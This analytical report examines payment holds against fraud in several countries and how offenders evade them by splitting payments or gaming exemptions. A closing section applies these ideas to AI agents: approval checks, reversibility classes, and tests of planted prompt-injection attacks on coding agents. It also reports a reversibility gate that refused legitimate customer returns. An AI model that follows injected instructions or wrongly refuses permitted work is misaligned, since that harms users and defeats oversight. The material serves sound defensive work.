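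Holding a payment does little good if staff do not question what the customer tells them. One victim told her bank that she was sending cryptocurrency to Iraq because her partner in the military could accept nothing else. Staff saw screenshots of the conversations and approved the payment. The bank missed the fraud in four interventions. Another firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts and got poor results in nearly all the cases reviewed.

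Some victims do not change their minds even after long efforts. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Banks can also ask the police to visit the victim under a national scheme called the Banking Protocol, but firms told the FCA that a visit does not always end the fraudster's influence over the victim. In rare cases, one firm closed the victim's account after everything else had failed.

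A victim can also reassure the bank without seeming evasive. Nichols reports in *Banking Ombudsman launches investigation after Westpac customer loses $323,000 in investment scam* that Westpac phoned a New Zealand customer to query the payment. According to Westpac, he said the money was going to an Australian account in his and his wife's names and did not mention an investment. He had made similar payments to Australia in the past year, and Westpac could not check who owned the account. A longer call would probably not have helped, but an answer from the Australian bank about who owned the account might have.

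None of these cases shows how many more victims would change their minds if the hold lasted a day longer. In South Korea, fraud rose after crypto exchanges suspended their delays. This is broader evidence that delays matter, but it doesn't show whether they had worked by changing victims' minds. To measure the effect of a longer hold, a bank could randomly assign suspicious payments to a maximum hold of one day or four days, ask customers in both groups the same questions, and follow them for a year. It would also have to count payments they made through other banks, or it might count a victim who sent the money that way as one it had saved.

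### Holds that lengthen in stages

Four business days is too short a hold for a victim who needs six weeks of persuasion, but holding every suspicious payment for six weeks would be intolerable for honest customers. American brokerage firms compromise for older and vulnerable clients by starting with a fairly short hold, which they can extend only if they meet further conditions.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, sets the conditions in its Rule 2165. The rule covers clients aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. The stages are:

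| Business days | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting the client |
| 16–25 | An internal review that supports this belief |
| 26–55 | The same, and a report to a state regulator, state agency or court |
| 56–145 (proposed) | Up to three 30-day extensions if the authorities need more time |

The firm must start its review immediately and normally has two business days to notify the people authorised to act on the account and the client's trusted contact. It does not notify anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The firm can talk to the trusted contact when the client insists that nothing is wrong.

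FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed a longer maximum hold of 145 business days, nearly seven months. The later stages, unlike the earlier ones, would depend on how much time the authorities need, so an agency's backlog could keep a client waiting months longer without any new evidence against the payment. The firm would still have to process transfers it did not consider fraudulent, such as regular bills, according to the law firm Bressler's summary, *FINRA proposes rule changes designed to help member firms combat financial exploitation*.

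The same notice proposed a shorter "speed bump" of up to five business days for clients of any age. FINRA had doubled this to ten by the time it filed the rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 13 August 2026. The speed bump would require a reasonable belief that fraud, such as identity theft or account takeover, was taking place. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide on such a filing after publishing it, according to FINRA's policy agenda (2026).

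State laws for banks vary more. *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days* (Nawrocki, 2026) describes a 2026 North Carolina law that lets banks and credit unions refuse or pause transfers and withdrawals by older adults and people with disabilities for up to 30 days. Before using this power, a bank must train its staff and adopt policies for applying it. It must also keep records for five years, which could reveal patterns of exploitation that a single case would not. Holds under a similar Georgia law generally expire after 15 business days.

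Some people in North Carolina worried that a month-long freeze would stop them from paying their bills. The law also protects banks that act in good faith from lawsuits. This protection makes staff less afraid to intervene, but it gives the bank less reason to hurry than a British bank, which must pay its customer's late fees.

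## Splitting payments and earning exemptions to avoid the hold

A fraudster who knows how a bank sorts payments into tiers can try to avoid a hold by splitting a large payment into several small ones, each below the amount that triggers a hold, or by using an account that the rules exempt. Banks counter splitting by adding payments together, which works fairly well within one account. Abuse of exemptions is harder to prevent. In South Korea, three-quarters of the money that victims of phone fraud lost through crypto exchanges between June and September 2025 went through exempt accounts.

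### Structuring in the United States

US law has dealt with splitting for decades, though in a rule about reports rather than delays. Since the early 1970s, US banks have had to report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in drug money can avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, which is called structuring. A bank must add together the cash transactions it knows one person made on the same business day, so three $9,000 deposits on a Monday count as $27,000. It does not have to add up deposits made on different days, and it cannot see deposits at other banks.

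In 1986 Congress made structuring a crime. The offence is splitting transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from nearby banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

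People also split cash for innocent reasons. A shop may bank its takings before they reach $10,000 because its insurance covers only that much cash on the premises. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten. A 2019 law restricted these seizures to money that came from a crime or that the owner had structured to hide a crime.

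A similar ban on splitting payments would do little to protect payment holds. The threat of prosecution may deter a shopkeeper, but a fraudster is already committing a more serious offence, so the bank has to detect the split while it can still stop the payments.

### Amounts just below the line

If people split payments to stay below the amount at which a rule starts, there will be too many payments just below that amount and too few just above it. Economists call this bunching. Palguta and Pertold, in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), found it in Czech public procurement, where officials kept the values of many contracts just under new thresholds above which an open tender was required.

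A bank could run the same test on the Korean hold on cash withdrawals, which applies to incoming transfers of 1 million won or more. It would have to account for common price points and round numbers, since many honest transfers are for exactly 1 million won and a shop may price something at 990,000 won for reasons unrelated to the hold. Korea lowered the threshold from 3 million won, so the most convincing evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of transfers that moved from just below 3 million to just below 1 million after the change. No such figures appear to be public.

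To keep every transfer below the threshold, a gang moving 12 million won needs five transfers if the threshold is 3 million and 13 if it is 1 million. But a computer can send 13 transfers almost as easily as five, so a bank that looks at each transfer separately gains little by lowering its threshold, and it delays more honest customers.

### Singapore's rolling total

A rolling total removes most of the benefit of splitting payments, because the bank compares everything the customer has sent within a moving time window with the threshold. Singapore's major retail banks introduced one on 15 October 2025. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), it covers current and savings accounts with balances of at least S$50,000. Before each digital transfer, the bank adds the amount to the withdrawals of the past 24 hours.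 If the total exceeds half the account's balance, the bank either holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with every later transfer out of the account.

Suppose a fraudster tries to take S$100,000 in five transfers of S$20,000. A rule that held only single payments above S$50,000 would release all five. DollarsAndSense's *How Long Will It Take To Transfer S$1 million* explains that under the rolling total, the third transfer brings the day's total to S$60,000 and triggers the hold.

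The bank notifies the customer at once, and she can cancel a held transfer in the app. If she does nothing, the bank sends the money after 24 hours. To release it sooner, she must verify the transfer with the bank, by a method that differs between banks. *Shared Responsibility Framework*, OCBC's customer page, tells customers to go to a cash machine with their card and PIN. This is a good defence against an intruder who controls the victim's phone from another country, since he cannot put her card in the machine. It is much weaker against a fraudster who has persuaded the victim to pay, because she can go to the machine herself. OCBC does not let customers opt out of the hold, so a fraudster cannot talk a victim into switching it off beforehand.

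The banks exempt recurring standing instructions and direct debits (known as GIRO), bill payments to organisations they recognise as billers, and cash withdrawals at branches and machines. These exemptions spare customers whose rent or tax falls due on the day of a large transfer, but each needs its own limit. For example, an intruder could set up a new standing instruction. The association does not say in its release whether a new instruction qualifies immediately, and a cautious bank would exempt only those that had run for some months.

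Customers also asked for an exemption for transfers to their own accounts at other banks. Fintech News Singapore reports that the banks' association and the Monetary Authority of Singapore refused. A bank cannot confirm who owns an account at another institution, and fraudsters have moved money through victims' own accounts before dispersing it. China's cash machine rule avoided this problem by exempting only the customer's accounts at the same bank.

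When the banks announced the hold, they said that their security measures had averted S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025. That figure predates the hold, so it does not measure the hold's effect. Scam losses in Singapore had also fallen by 12.6% in the first half of the year, so a further fall after October could be the same trend continuing. No comparable figure for the hold appears to be public. The most useful figures would be the number of transfers that customers cancelled during the 24 hours and the number they released early and later reported as fraud.

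### How to drain an account under the limit

A patient offender can still empty the account in about 48 hours without triggering a hold. Suppose it holds S$100,000 and he transfers S$49,000 at nine on Monday morning. That is 49% of the balance, so the bank sends it at once, leaving S$51,000. Just after nine on Tuesday, Monday's transfer drops out of the 24-hour window, and he sends S$25,000, or 49% of what is left. The remaining S$26,000 is below the S$50,000 minimum for a hold, so on Wednesday he can take it all in one transfer.

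Larger accounts take only slightly longer to empty. An offender who takes half the balance each day leaves B/2ⁿ of an original balance B after n days, so doubling the balance adds one day. DollarsAndSense worked out the schedule for honest customers who had sold a home and wanted to move S$1 million. They could send S$499,999 on the first day and about S$250,000 on the second, and the last S$31,251 would leave on the sixth. A fraudster can use the same schedule because the threshold is public. The banks had a good reason to publish it, since they wanted customers to plan urgent payments in advance.

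The rule still helps the victim in this example. The intruder gets S$49,000 instead of the S$100,000 he could have taken in the first minute, and the customer then has a day to see the alert on her phone and call the bank before he can take more. The rolling total therefore limits how fast money can leave, and it protects about half the balance of anyone who notices a theft within 24 hours. It does much less for victims of slow investment scams who send a little every week.

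The limit is a share of the balance, so it reflects how much a loss would matter to the customer better than it reflects the amount at risk. Someone with S$1 million can lose almost S$500,000 before the bank holds anything, while a transfer of S$31,000 from an account with S$60,000 has to wait. The hold doesn't protect someone whose entire savings are S$49,000, because the balance is below the minimum. The rule also doesn't stop mules with small accounts. If a mule with S$2,000 receives S$40,000 from a victim, the balance is still below the minimum, so the mule can pass on the whole amount at once unless another control prevents it.

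### Half of which balance?

The effect of the rule depends on when the bank measures the balance, which neither the association's release nor OCBC's page specifies. Suppose a customer with S$100,000 sends S$30,000 and then tries to send S$15,000 an hour later. The two transfers total 45% of the balance at the start of the window, so the second would go through if the bank used that balance. But they total 64% of the S$70,000 in the account just before the second transfer, so the bank would hold it if it used that balance instead. The example of five S$20,000 transfers doesn't show which balance the bank uses, because the third transfer triggers the hold under both measures.

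Splitting a payment could also avoid the hold by taking the balance below the S$50,000 minimum, if the bank checks the minimum before each transfer. An offender who finds S$60,000 in an account could send S$15,000 first, then send the remaining S$45,000 immediately. OCBC seems to apply the minimum to the balance before the first transfer, since it describes more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaving cumulatively within 24 hours. A bank should apply it that way, because otherwise an offender can avoid the hold by making a small payment first.

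However, a limit based on the starting balance can be too low when money arrives during the day. A customer who had S$60,000 yesterday and received S$1 million from a house sale this morning would trigger the hold by sending S$100,000, less than a tenth of what she now has. The bank can avoid this by adding the day's receipts to the starting balance, but it should then prevent offenders from raising the limit by sending the same money in and out of the account several times.

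### Other ways of adding up payments

A bank can choose which payments count toward a total and for how long. Each choice blocks one way of avoiding the hold but leaves another available.

| What the bank adds up | What it catches | How an offender can still split |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on one calendar day | Several payments in an afternoon | Half before midnight and half after |
| Payments in the past 24 hours | Payments on either side of midnight | One instalment a day |
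| Payments in the past seven days | Daily instalments | Weekly instalments |
| Payments to one payee | Instalments to one mule account | Several mule accounts |
| Payments from all the customer's accounts at the bank | Moving money between accounts first | Accounts at other banks |
| Payments into one account from all senders | Many victims paying one mule | More mules |

A longer window slows the offender down but also catches more ordinary spending. A customer with S$80,000 who pays S$12,000 on each of four days for a wedding sends 60% of her savings within a week, but only 15% on any one day. Only a bank that totals payments over seven days would hold her last one. A bank could combine two windows with different limits, such as 50% in 24 hours and 70% in seven days. An offender who found S$100,000 could take at most S$70,000 in the first week, and most honest customers would never notice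 the second limit.

Per-payee totals cause fewer false alarms than whole-account totals, because a customer paying ten suppliers does not look like someone sending ten instalments to a stranger. But an offender with enough mule accounts can still split a payment among them. If each payee can receive S$10,000 a day without a hold, the offender needs five mules to move S$50,000 in a day. Using more mules has drawbacks for the offender, since each wants a share of the money and has an account that a bank may already suspect. Even so, a per-payee total is most useful alongside a total for the whole account.

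No single bank can count the payments a customer makes from accounts at other banks. Someone with S$49,000 at each of two Singaporean banks has S$98,000 and falls below the minimum at both. Banks can partly make up for this by sharing information. In October 2025 South Korea opened a platform through which about 130 financial companies can exchange data on phone fraud in real time, according to the Financial Services Commission's *AI-based Anti-phising Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) Launched* (2025). A warning about a known mule account helps every bank whose customers might pay it. To keep a common running total, banks would have to share much more, including the ordinary payments of people nobody suspects.

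### Thresholds that customers cannot see

A bank can also keep its threshold secret. Singapore's banks have published the 50% rule, but they say they also hold or reject payments because of other risk factors, which they do not list. An offender who stays at 49% can therefore still have a payment held.

A fixed hold threshold does not stay secret for long if offenders can test it. Suppose a gang knows that a bank starts holding payments somewhere below 1 million won. It sends 500,000 won, then 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Seven payments are enough to find the threshold to within 10,000 won. Mules who work for the same gang can share what they learn, while honest customers still don't know the threshold because they never run such tests.

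Random holds are harder for fraudsters to test because they have no fixed cutoff, and they make splitting riskier. Suppose a bank holds 2% of payments below its threshold at random. A fraudster who splits a theft into ten payments has an 18% chance of having at least one held, and with 50 payments the chance is 64%. One held payment may be enough if staff then look at the others. But honest customers who make many small payments also face more holds. A customer who makes 30 payments a month would have one held roughly every seven weeks. A bank could reduce this by limiting random holds to payments to new payees.

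### Korea's delay on crypto withdrawals

These totals don't matter if the account is exempt. The clearest evidence comes from South Korea's crypto exchanges, which delay withdrawals because criminals often use cryptocurrency to move stolen money. A fraudster posing as an investigator, a bank or a relative persuades the victim to send money to a bank account linked to an exchange. The fraudster then buys cryptocurrency with the money and moves it to an outside wallet or a foreign platform, where it becomes hard to trace. Delaying that withdrawal gives the victim and the bank time to freeze the account.

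The exchanges had applied such delays voluntarily since 2019. In the second half of 2024, three of them dropped the delay, citing inconvenience to users among their reasons. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* gives the average number of times a month that banks suspended payments on linked accounts because of phone fraud:

| Exchange | Delay dropped | Monthly suspensions before | Monthly suspensions after |
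|---|---|---|---|
| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 |
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 | 402 |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 |

The monthly total across the three exchanges rose from 16 to 514. A change this large is unlikely to be chance, and the exchanges dropped the delay in different months, so a single event on one date cannot explain all three increases. The counts are more reliable than the sums of money published with them. Those sums imply an average of about 2.5 million won per case at Bithumb and 94 million at Coinone, so the exchanges may have measured the amounts differently.

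The figures do not show how much fraud the delay had prevented nationwide. Gangs could choose between exchanges and had good reason to move to those without a delay. If a gang switched to Bithumb from laundering money through another exchange or through cash, suspensions at Bithumb rose without any additional victims. Crypto trading also surged in late 2024, which gave fraudsters more accounts to hide among. The comparison is still strong evidence that offenders notice a delay and prefer to avoid it, as they did with China's cash machines.

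Regulators announced on 8 May 2025 that they would strengthen the system, and the three exchanges said they would bring the delay back that month. A standard version began on 24 June at every exchange that trades in won, according to DAXA (2025), the exchanges' joint body. Customers cannot withdraw any cryptocurrency for 72 hours after their first deposit. Each later deposit starts a 24-hour hold, but only on cryptocurrency worth as much as that deposit. A customer who already owns 50 million won of cryptocurrency and deposits another 5 million can still withdraw the original 50 million at once.

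Holding only newly deposited money is a sensible way to spare established customers delays, because stolen money has to be deposited before it can be withdrawn. But the exchanges went further and let some customers skip the delay.

### The accounts that skipped the delay

The Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, later checked which accounts fraudsters had used at the exchanges from June to September 2025. Its figures appear in 채 (2026), in *거래소 출금 지연 뚫렸다…사기계좌 59%가 예외, 송금했다면 은행·거래소·경찰 동시 신고*, a Korean news report:

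| Accounts used in fraud | Number | Losses (won) | Average loss (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the delay | 1,490 (59%) | 170.5 billion (75.5%) | About 114 million |
| Not exempt | 1,036 (41%) | 55.2 billion (24.5%) | About 53 million |
| All | 2,526 | 225.7 billion | About 89 million |

The average loss through an exempt account was roughly $80,000, more than twice the average through an account subject to the delay. Gangs may have saved their exempt accounts for the largest thefts, or exempt accounts may have lost more because payments from them weren't delayed. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

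The 59% alone does not show that exempt accounts were more dangerous than others, because that depends on how many customers were exempt. If 20% were, an exempt account was almost six times as likely as any other to be used in fraud, but if 70% were, it was about 40% less likely. In the second case, the exchanges would have exempted safer customers, as they intended, and most of the stolen money would still have passed through exempt accounts.

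The share of losses matters more to the design of a hold than the relative risk. The delay could not have prevented the loss of the 170.5 billion won, because the accounts involved were exempt. Ending every exemption would not have saved all of that money, since some mules would have waited 72 hours and some victims would have noticed too late. The 1,036 other accounts show that a delay does not stop every fraud.

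After the delay returned, fraudsters used about 630 accounts a month across the exchanges, more than the 514 monthly suspensions at the three exchanges that had dropped it. The counts cover different exchanges and different events, so the higher number does not necessarily mean the delay failed. But there is no sign in the figures of a return to the 16 a month of early 2024, and the exemptions are a plausible reason.

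### What a good record costs

Each exchange had set its own conditions for an exemption. One looked at how many days a customer had traded and their membership history, another counted deposits and withdrawals, and a third considered the amounts traded and any record of financial incidents. 채 describes conditions such as length of membership and trading history as easy to meet. *South Korea tightens crypto withdrawal rules to curb fraud* (2026), a news article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, reports that fraudsters manipulated their trading histories to fit each exchange's criteria, then moved stolen money out within minutes.

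A trading history is cheap to create. Suppose an exchange charges 0.05% per trade and a mule buys and sells 10 million won of cryptocurrency ten times. The fees come to 100,000 won, less than a thousandth of the average loss through an exempt account. The mule still has the 10 million won, give or take price changes, and can use it to build up the next account.

A gang can't make an account age faster, but it can age many accounts at once. If an exemption requires six months of membership, a gang that opens 100 accounts today will have 100 exempt accounts in six months. The requirement slows down a new gang and gives exchanges more time to find the accounts, but it hardly affects a gang that opens new accounts every month.

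Fraudsters probably did not create all 1,490 accounts themselves. Some may have belonged to people who had traded honestly for years and then sold or lent their accounts, and others to customers whose log-in details fraudsters had stolen. In both cases the record is genuine, so a stricter test of the record would not reveal the problem. The exchange has to notice that someone else is using the account, for example from a sudden change in habits, device or withdrawal address.

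In August 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), in *暗号資産を用いた詐欺被害等防止に向けた対策の一層の強化について（要請）*, asked all crypto exchanges to restrict withdrawals for a period after a deposit or purchase. It singled out customers who withdraw large sums, or withdraw often, soon after the restriction ends, a group that includes mules who wait out the hold. It also asked exchanges to tell customers that selling an account is a crime and to look more closely at applicants who resemble past offenders.

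### Making an exemption less valuable

An exchange can make an exemption harder to earn or reduce what an offender gains from it. The first approach works best when the exchange requires evidence that an offender cannot produce alone, such as a salary from an employer the exchange can check. Twenty trades between an offender's own accounts prove very little. Even outside evidence fails when the offender buys or steals a genuine account, so reducing the gain matters too.

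Exchanges could reduce the gain by limiting the exemption to amounts in line with the customer's record. Suppose an exchange exempts withdrawals of up to twice the largest one the customer has made without trouble in the past year. A mule whose largest such withdrawal was 10 million won could then move 20 million without a delay, but the rest of a 114 million won theft would have to wait. To withdraw the whole amount immediately, the gang would first have to put 57 million won through the account and leave it there long enough to count. The limit should apply to a rolling total, or the mule could take out the full 114 million in six withdrawals of 19 million won.

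The exchange can also suspend the exemption and restore the ordinary delay after an important change, such as a new phone, a new withdrawal address or an unusually large deposit from a stranger. This resembles Singapore's 12-hour wait after someone activates a security token. It addresses stolen accounts, which no test of past behaviour can do. Honest customers would occasionally lose their exemption, usually for a day.

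Exempt accounts need random audits, as released payments do. If an exchange held and checked 1% of exempt withdrawals at random, it could discover before many victims complained that gangs were commonly using one of its exemption conditions.

### The April 2026 standard

On 8 April 2026 the Financial Services Commission and the Financial Supervisory Service announced a single standard for exemptions, which took effect the same month. Every exchange must now consider how often and for how long a customer has traded, and how much they have deposited and withdrawn. The standard also lists conditions that rule out an exemption. Customers can still withdraw immediately if they have an urgent reason unrelated to phone fraud, such as a liquidation. Exchanges must check exempt customers more closely at least once a year, including where their money comes from. The authorities are also planning a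 system to detect abnormal withdrawals.

The authorities tested the standard on customer data from the end of 2025 and found that almost everyone who used to skip the delay would now have to wait, but accounts of the exact figure differ. MEXC's article quotes the regulator as expecting a fall to "less than 1% of existing customers". The Korean wording in 채's report reads more naturally as less than 1% of the number who were exempt before. If an exchange had a million customers and had exempted 400,000 of them, fewer than 10,000 would still be exempt on the first reading and fewer than 4,000 on the second.

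Much of the improvement probably comes from this cut in numbers. The new criteria still rely on trading history, and a gang with more time and money can build one that meets the requirements for frequency, duration and amounts. The yearly check has a similar weakness, because stolen money can leave within an hour and an account can change hands the day after its check. The authorities seem aware of this, since they have promised to review the criteria regularly for new ways around them.

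The standard also shows how much protection an exchange gives up by exempting customers generously. A delay that 40% of customers skip causes fewer complaints but protects little. Reducing exemptions to 1% of customers makes the delay cover nearly all the fraud, but it also brings back the inconvenience that exchanges cited when they dropped the delay in 2024. DAXA's 24-hour rule reduces that inconvenience for established customers because it applies only to new money.

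### What the next figures will not show

A comparison of fraud before and after April 2026 will be hard to interpret. The share of fraud that passes through exempt accounts will almost certainly fall, because so few accounts are still exempt. If only 1% are, that share could drop from 59% to 5% even if victims lose as much as before through payments that go out after the delay. Total losses, including money that leaves through other channels, are a better measure.

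Other changes overlap with the standard, and any of them could be the cause if losses fall. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector* (2025) announced further action against phone fraud on 28 August 2025, in the middle of the four months that serve as the "before" period. The data-sharing platform opened two months later. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Revised Rules on Telecom-based Financial Fraud to Bolster Response against Vishing Scams* (2026), the National Assembly passed a law in March 2026 that extended the rules on fraud losses to crypto exchanges.

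The new law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, applies the procedures for suspending payments and refunding victims to the exchanges themselves, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Extends Fraud Recovery Rules to Virtual-Asset Exchanges*. Victims now have more reason to report crypto fraud, and there are more accounts to suspend. Suspensions could therefore rise even as fraud falls, so any comparison with Bithumb's 13 or 402 a month needs to adjust for the change.

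Comparing customers who only just qualify for an exemption with those who only just miss it would not solve these problems. The two groups would be less alike than in most settings, because the people most determined to end up just above the line are the ones manufacturing a history. The exchanges could avoid this by applying the 24-hour delay to a random half of the customers who qualify for an exemption. The difference in losses between the two halves would measure what the exemption costs, and the difference in complaints would give some idea of what it is worth. With so few exempt customers left, the exchanges would probably have to pool their data to get a clear answer.

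## Which parts of bank practice carry over to AI agents

South Korea's regulators could count the exempt accounts that fraudsters had used and add up the losses in won. A company that runs AI agents would struggle to do the same for its own exemptions, because agent actions vary more than payments do. An agent might refund a customer, delete old files and email a supplier, and only the refund has an obvious monetary value.

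Bank holds depend on five things, which agent actions have to varying degrees:

| | Payments | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit of loss | Yes, money | Substitute: rough scales of severity |
| Millions of labelled past cases | Yes, though labels arrive late | Mostly lacking. Substitutes: planted tests and graded logs |
| Known payee | Yes, an account at a bank | Sometimes, but with no shared record of its past |
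| Someone to telephone | Yes, the payer | Yes, while the user is available |
| Rules on who bears the loss | Yes, in law and contracts | Mostly lacking, unless existing rules or contracts apply |

### Severity scores and missing labels

The amount of a payment is a fair first estimate of the loss if it is fraudulent. An instruction to delete a folder comes with no such figure, so developers use rough scales instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent, describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of agents that can quit risky tasks, grades their actions by both the likelihood and the severity of a bad outcome, which correspond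 to p and L in the hold-length model.

A scale like this ranks actions, but it does not show whether a 10 is twice as bad as a 5 or a million times as bad. To calculate a hold, a company would have to assign each level a sum of money. The sum can be rough, because the best hold in the earlier model grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

Missing labels are a harder problem. The victim of a stolen payment usually complains, but a wrongly deleted file may go unnoticed until someone needs it, so developers create their own labels. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve its automatic check, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Such tests measure what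 share of dangerous actions a check catches, but not how often agents attempt them in ordinary use, so they cannot supply a calibrated probability.

The tests are also small by banking standards. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded while the check was on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the rate could be as high as about 4%. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded with the check off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

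### Recipients, users and liability

Many agent actions have a destination that resembles a payee, such as an email address, a code repository or a server. A company can list the destinations it trusts, but for unfamiliar ones there appears to be no equivalent of Brazil's Pix directory of receiving accounts. Some actions do not fit the comparison, such as a deletion, which has no recipient, or a public post, which may have thousands.

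For an agent, the person to contact is the user who set the task. Unlike a victim of APP fraud, a user usually has no reason to defend an agent's mistake. But the user has to be available to respond, and may not be if the agent runs unattended. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight.

The agent can answer questions at any hour, but its answers need checking. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A reviewer should therefore ask for facts that other systems can confirm, such as a file's destination address.

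Few rules determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's open standard for purchases by agents, asks whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment company should be accountable. The standard provides signed evidence for disputes, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves others to resolve them. IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable and advises it to define its suppliers' obligations by contract.

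A company whose agent works only on the company's own files has better incentives than a bank, because it bears the harm both from bad actions and from delays to good ones. A bank's customers bear most of the harm from its delays. The incentives get worse when an agent's mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, such as customers whose data it leaks.

### Reversibility and reach in place of the amount

Nearly all transfers are hard to reverse, so a bank can rank possible losses by amount alone. Agent actions range from fully reversible to permanent, so reversibility is the closest counterpart to transfer amount.

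*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes. All the tools connect to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is no effect to undo | 333 | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
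| R3 | Only with human help or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | 115 | Never act without approval |

An action qualifies for R1 only if someone has saved the previous state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

The middle classes are small, and 115 of the 203 tools that change something have irreversible effects, so a company may need only a few tiers. However, these counts do not show how often agents use each tool. The classifications are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher.

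Researchers also disagree about basic cases, such as messages sent by mistake. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that operate software through its screens, an agent can compensate for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi class any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, because deleting it does not make the reader forget it. The stricter view is safer for confidential information, but a correction is probably enough for a wrong meeting time.

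An action that is reversible in one program can be permanent in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tabs without saving and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor. A company therefore has to test recovery on its own systems, because it can't tell from a tool's name whether an action is reversible.

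Actions also become harder to undo over time. In another of their experiments, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. An action that is easy to undo after a minute may therefore deserve a hold if nobody will check it until next week.

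The number of people affected also matters. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions in mobile apps, added a category for effects on other users. It also separated actions that someone can undo completely from those that leave traces, such as a confirmation email. A wrong price is equally irreversible whether it is sent to one customer or 5,000, but sending it to 5,000 is far more expensive.

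### Why irreversible does not mean wrong

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested using reversibility alone to decide whether an agent may act. Before the agent changes anything, a program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. An exact undo scores close to 1, an undo with a cost such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

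They tried it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the larger ones often did worse. On shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program most often refused to process returns of delivered orders (150 times with that model), which customers legitimately ask for.

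Even the improvement on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version of the program with nearly every means of undoing an action removed, so it refused almost all changes. This version raised the score by 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080. The researchers also had no independent labels showing which refused actions would have done harm.

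The experiment treated a measure of the stakes as a measure of how likely an error was. A bank that refused every large payment would make the same mistake. Reversibility and reach indicate how much harm an action could do if it is wrong, but a company needs other signals to judge whether it is wrong.

### First contact and departure from the task

Banks' other signals have plausible counterparts too. As with payments, a harmless action can trigger every one of them.

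| Bank signal | Agent counterpart | Reading that raises the risk | Harmless action with the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Reversibility and reach | Emailing 5,000 customers | A planned newsletter |
| New payee | First contact with a recipient or system | Uploading a file to an unknown server | Using a new supplier's website |
| Unusual behaviour | Departure from the task or from past behaviour | Changing access rights while fixing a typo | The typo is in a protected file |
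| Rolling total | Similar actions added together | Deleting 400 files in small batches | Clearing a temporary folder |

First contact is a weak signal on its own, since agents constantly visit new websites. It is more useful when combined with what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi used records of 2,158 earlier runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to test a rule that requires approval when an agent that has read data tries to do anything that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the rule would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have covered 18 of them.

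All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Doing so added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But the rule still required approval 1,904 times in those runs, or before about 22% of the agent's steps, whereas Ant International intervened in 0.5% of payments. The rule would have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task. The 29 attacks are also too few to show that the rule is reliable. Even if they were a random sample, the rule could miss up to about 10% of such attacks.

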